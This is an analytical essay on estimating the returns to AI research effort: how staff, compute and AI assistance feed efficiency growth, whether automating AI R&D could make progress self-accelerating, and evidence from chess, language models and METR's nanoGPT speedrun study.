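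The timing of AI assistance, another possible explanation for faster progress, does not fit the start of the acceleration. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI systems probably did little of the laboratories' research. AI could have contributed to faster progress in later years, though Anthropic stated in September 2026 that it saw no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

This statement limits how much AI could have contributed, but the contribution could still be substantial. If AI assistance had raised research effort by half, progress would be 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, well short of a doubling. With λ at 0.5, even tripling the effort would make progress only 1.7 times as fast. The word "sustained" also allows for short bursts of faster progress. A company whose staff and computing are growing cannot identify AI's share from the pace of progress alone, because it must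 first estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

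## Estimating research effort and the returns to it

To predict how progress would respond to a change in research effort, a forecaster needs to know how fast effort grew in the past as well as how fast the field progressed. Two fields can have identical output records even if one kept its staff constant while the other doubled its staff every year. Once staffing stops growing, they will progress at very different rates.

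### The returns ratio

Taking logarithms of the growth rate in the research law, δ · R^λ · A^(−β), and following each term over time gives

yearly change in ln(g_A) = λ · g_R − β · g_A

Here g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R the growth rate of effort, both in log points a year. If efficiency grows steadily, the left side is zero, which gives

returns to research = λ/β = g_A / g_R

An analyst can therefore calculate the returns without knowing λ, β or the number of researchers.

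The ratio is less reliable when growth isn't steady. With β equal to 1, effort growing by 0.86 log points a year and g_A itself rising by 10% a year, the ratio understates the true returns by about 0.12.

### Measures of effort

Bloom et al. (2020), which compared research effort with results across many industries, measured effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. If spending rises from $100 million to $300 million while the wage rises from $100,000 to $150,000, measured effort doubles, because the money would pay for 2,000 researchers instead of 1,000. This method corrects for rising wages and counts spending on equipment as well as people.

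Dividing spending by wages is a poor measure of research effort in AI, because much of the money buys computing, which gets cheaper while wages rise. Suppose a laboratory spends the same amount on computing two years in a row. If computing per dollar rises by 50% and wages rise by 10%, the laboratory gets 50% more computing, but its spending divided by wages falls by 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues instead measure the growth of each input separately and weight it by its share of research spending:

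g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

L stands for human researchers, E for computing used in experiments and K for computing that runs AI systems as researchers. Each S is an input's share of spending, and the three shares add to 1. The shares can serve as weights because a company that minimises costs moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same amount of research. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. If companies misjudge what is useful, the shares reflect their beliefs about each input rather than its real contribution.

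The published evidence for this calculation is thin.

| Input | Evidence that Cunningham and colleagues found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Total staff at leading laboratories grew 2–3 times a year in 2023–2025 | The difference between researchers and other staff, and between senior and junior researchers |
| Computing for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs; the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year | Its share of all research spending, including salaries, and how fast experiments in particular grow |
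| Computing for AI researchers | No spending data | Both its share and its growth rate |

Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental computing both triple every year. They leave out AI systems that do research because these probably still account for a small share of spending. The shares of the two inputs are unknown, but since both grow at the same rate, effort grows by 1.10 log points a year whatever the shares are. Combined with a yearly tripling of efficiency, this gives returns of exactly 1.

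Leaving out AI researchers is becoming harder to justify. The 100-fold growth in six months that OpenAI reported for its internal coding assistants is 9.2 log points a year. If an input growing that fast averaged just 2% of research spending, it would raise the growth of effort to about 1.26 log points and lower the returns to 0.87. Growth at this pace is also far from steady, so the simple ratio would no longer be a good estimate.

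Other analysts measure research effort by staff alone. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines this with a figure of about 0.88 for AI laboratories and arrives at an estimate of 0.86, or 2.4 times a year. The next table shows his estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92 log points a year, divided by this and other measures of effort.

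| Measure of effort | Growth in log points a year | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff and experimental computing, both tripling | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| Staff (one third) and computing for experiments (two thirds) | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The choice of efficiency estimate matters about as much. With staff growth of 0.86, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives returns of 1.28, and a tenfold gain gives 2.7.

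Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four of the disputed rates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running language models (1.17 log points a year). The rest is split equally between language-model pretraining (0.99), image classification (0.92) and the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale (0.09). Giving all four equal weight would lower the returns from 1.07 to 0.92. Leaving out the 0.09 rate would raise them to 1.26. Whether the returns are above or below 1 therefore depends on a judgment about how relevant each study is.

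### Why the threshold is 1

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the workforce doubles whenever efficiency does. Returns of 1 are then the dividing line between efficiency doublings that come faster and faster and ones that come more and more slowly. With returns of 1 and λ at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, and the doubled workforce supplies it in the same time.

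Returns only slightly above 1 would make little practical difference. The table shows what would happen after full automation if λ were 1 and the returns stayed constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency before automation | Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (0.92 log points) | 1.07 | 96% | 51 |
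| 3 times | 1.28 | 86% | 15 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 65% | 5 |

Fifty-one doublings would multiply efficiency by about 2 × 10¹⁵. Progress would very likely reach some limit before then, so the future would be much the same whether returns are 1.07 or 0.99.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, gives a faster projection. It averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI to get a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and returns of about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

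But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling effort brings 2.6 times the improvement in the same year, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same returns, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 if it were 0.5, so the returns ratio determines whether progress speeds up but not how quickly.

The threshold also rests on several assumptions that may be wrong:

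- **Efficiency and researchers:** Each doubling of efficiency has to double the AI workforce. This is reasonable for a fall in the computing needed to run a model. Most published estimates concern the computing needed to train one, which lets a developer build a better model instead of running more copies.
- **Experiments:** A shortage of computing for experiments must not hold back the larger workforce.
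- **Constant returns:** Returns may fall as the remaining ideas get harder to find, and physical limits must eventually push them below 1.
- **Very fast growth:** Economists have tested the research law mainly on growth of a few percent a year. It may not hold for a workforce that doubles every few months.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that also applies when humans still do part of the research:

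returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

A response, or elasticity, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They apply the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that a rise of one log point in training compute (about 2.7-fold) adds 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency adds the same amount. If the returns are 1, progress sustains itself when each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5).

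Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive with Claude. Spread over the 16 index points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a doubling of productivity would give only 4% per point.

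Their conclusion is sensitive to the returns, however. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and effort still triples, the returns are 2.1 and the required response falls to 7% per point. The survey's 9% would be enough, but the more cautious 4% would not.

### Estimates for chess and AI

Researchers can fit the research law to yearly data for a single field instead of dividing one average growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues did this for computer chess, measuring effort by the number of tests on Stockfish's shared testing platform. They estimated returns of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. From this, Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12.

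Test counts have the advantage of including failed ideas, which never appear in a released program. But a small adjustment to one number and a new way of evaluating positions can each count as one test. If programmers began testing more small adjustments as computing became cheaper, effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true returns are higher than 0.83.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in a field. Their estimates for AI are higher than their estimate for chess.

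| Field | Measure of effort | Returns | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests on Stockfish's platform | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | Authors of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

Reinforcement learning, the third field, had an even wider 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models was entirely above 1.

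These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the fit and assume that the author count is a good measure of effort. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out neighbouring fields biases the estimated returns if those fields grow at a different rate. Research on language models has also moved into companies that publish less than universities. If the number of researchers who don't publish grew faster than the number of authors, the estimate of 1.89 is too high.

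Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise. The difference between chess and language models could reflect a real difference between the fields, or it could come from counting tests for chess and authors for language models.

### The effect of rising compute

All the estimates for AI come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues argue that the estimated returns are therefore probably too high to use in a forecast where computing power stays fixed. More computers let researchers run more and larger experiments, so an analyst who divides efficiency growth by staff growth credits the staff with improvements that depended on the computers.

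The last row of the table of effort measures allows a rough calculation of how large this effect might be. In that row, staff make up a third of research spending and computing for experiments two thirds, and the returns to the two together are 0.80. If AI systems replace the staff and the stock of computers stops growing, total effort still rises in step with efficiency, provided that better algorithms let those computers run proportionally more experiments. The threshold therefore remains 1, and returns of 0.80 are slightly below it.

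If useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, better algorithms let a developer train a better model with the same computers, but not run more experiments of the required size. Only the research labour grows, so a doubling of efficiency raises effort by a third of a doubling. Multiplying 0.80 by one third gives 0.27, far below the threshold. The staff-only ratio for the same history was 1.07.

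The calculation assumes that the importance of labour and computing stays the same however much of each is available. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value of 0 means that researchers need labour and computing in fixed proportions, while a value above 1 means that either can largely make up for a shortage of the other. They found 2.58 when they counted all research computing, but −0.10, effectively 0, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. Their data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

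Scale dependence also raises the estimates, because part of the past growth in efficiency came from using older inventions in larger training runs. Using the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, Tadepalli calculates that the part of past progress that doesn't depend on scale was 0.09 log points a year. Dividing this by staff growth of 0.86 gives returns of 0.10. That estimate is probably too low, because researchers who expected computing to stay fixed would look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale.

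Other errors bias estimates of the returns downward. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools for using a model. They also point out that a more capable AI may find ideas that no number of weaker ones would. Nobody has measured how much of the upward bias these two omissions offset.

### Is effort now easier to measure than progress?

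Grace measured outputs because effort was hard to observe. Tadepalli's results seem to suggest that measuring outputs is the bigger problem for AI, since uncertainty about efficiency growth affects his conclusion much more than uncertainty about effort does.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing produces on those tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. To account for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of the model's six inputs from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

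He then calculated how much of the variance in this yes-or-no result would disappear, on average, if one input were known exactly. Knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45%, and knowing the growth of effort would remove 11%. Knowing all the inputs except the growth of efficiency would remove 24%.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. Efficiency growth ranges from 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, almost a factor of five, while effort growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15, less than a factor of two. His central estimate of effort growth counts only staff and treats the contribution of AI researchers as small. The upper end includes computing for experiments, but the lower end just mirrors the upper end around the central estimate.

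Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Starting the range for effort there would make it wider but still defensible, and effort would then contribute more than efficiency to the variance of the log of the returns ratio. Effort's contribution would be about 0.24, up from 0.03 with the range he used, compared with about 0.16 for efficiency. Staff at the leading laboratories may well be the better measure, but choosing between the two groups raises Grace's problem of whose work to count.

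The comparison also uses a different kind of output from Grace's. She recorded solving times and ratings, whereas efficiency growth in AI is a residual, which is uncertain partly because laboratories often keep their training compute secret. Tadepalli's result is good evidence that better efficiency estimates would be valuable, but it doesn't show that research effort has become easy to measure, because a staff count leaves out most of what makes effort hard to measure.

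The two growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012. If effort grew more slowly during that decade than it has since, dividing the older efficiency rates by recent staff growth understates the returns.

### Asking researchers how long they worked

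In July 2026, METR estimated research effort directly for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. From May 2024 to April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records and asked them about six in particular. Those six took about 140 hours of work and cut the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours of work for each 1% reduction.

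METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, partly because failed ideas leave little trace in the final code. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a record for which the model estimated about 7. METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews and arrived at roughly 1,650 hours for the whole contest. The later records took about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, which METR rounds to $2,500 at a wage of $150 an hour.

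Even in this small, public project, it is unclear which hours to count. One of the two contributors estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, outside the work on particular records. METR's total leaves out such time and the research behind ideas that contributors took from published papers.

Each 1% improvement cost about $200 in the first 18 records, less than a tenth of the later cost. The early records mostly used known techniques that other people had already paid to develop. These figures exclude that earlier spending, so the rise in cost overstates how much harder ideas became to find.

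Among the later records, the hours of work needed for a 1% improvement hardly changed while training speed doubled. In the research law, this means that β is about 0 and the returns to research effort are extremely high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of hours are too rough to rule out a moderate rise in the hours needed.

METR collected these numbers to compare human researchers with AI agents. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as humans would with the same money. The agent is more cost-effective below that budget, and humans are above it. METR had six models try to improve on the 78th record, spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, so their horizon was $0. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

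These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest assumed cost. The comparison also puts the agents at some disadvantage, because their budgets include compute for experiments while the human cost covers only labour. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' spending, and METR thinks a better setup would waste less. Even so, the best agent cut training time by only about 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for roughly 60% of that gain. AI agents working alone would therefore have added little to research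 effort on this problem.

Anthropic has measured effort on a much larger scale by dividing its research and development into 378 task categories. It weights each category by the staff time spent on it and rates how far AI has automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

This is close to the record of working time that Grace lacked, but the 26% can't go directly into the returns ratio. If AI did 26% of the work without using any staff time, and all the work had to advance together, the same staff could concentrate on the other 74% and finish everything 1.35 times as fast. Effort would then have risen by 35%. The true gain would be smaller if people still spend time supervising AI, and larger if AI also helps with the remaining tasks. Anthropic published only total shares, without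 the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't calculate whether the true gain is above or below 35%.

Even with complete records of working time, it would be hard to separate the effects of effort and computing on efficiency, because all three have grown together. Ho and Whitfill therefore favour experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more computing to others, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of the extra researchers. As a cheaper alternative, laboratories could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.
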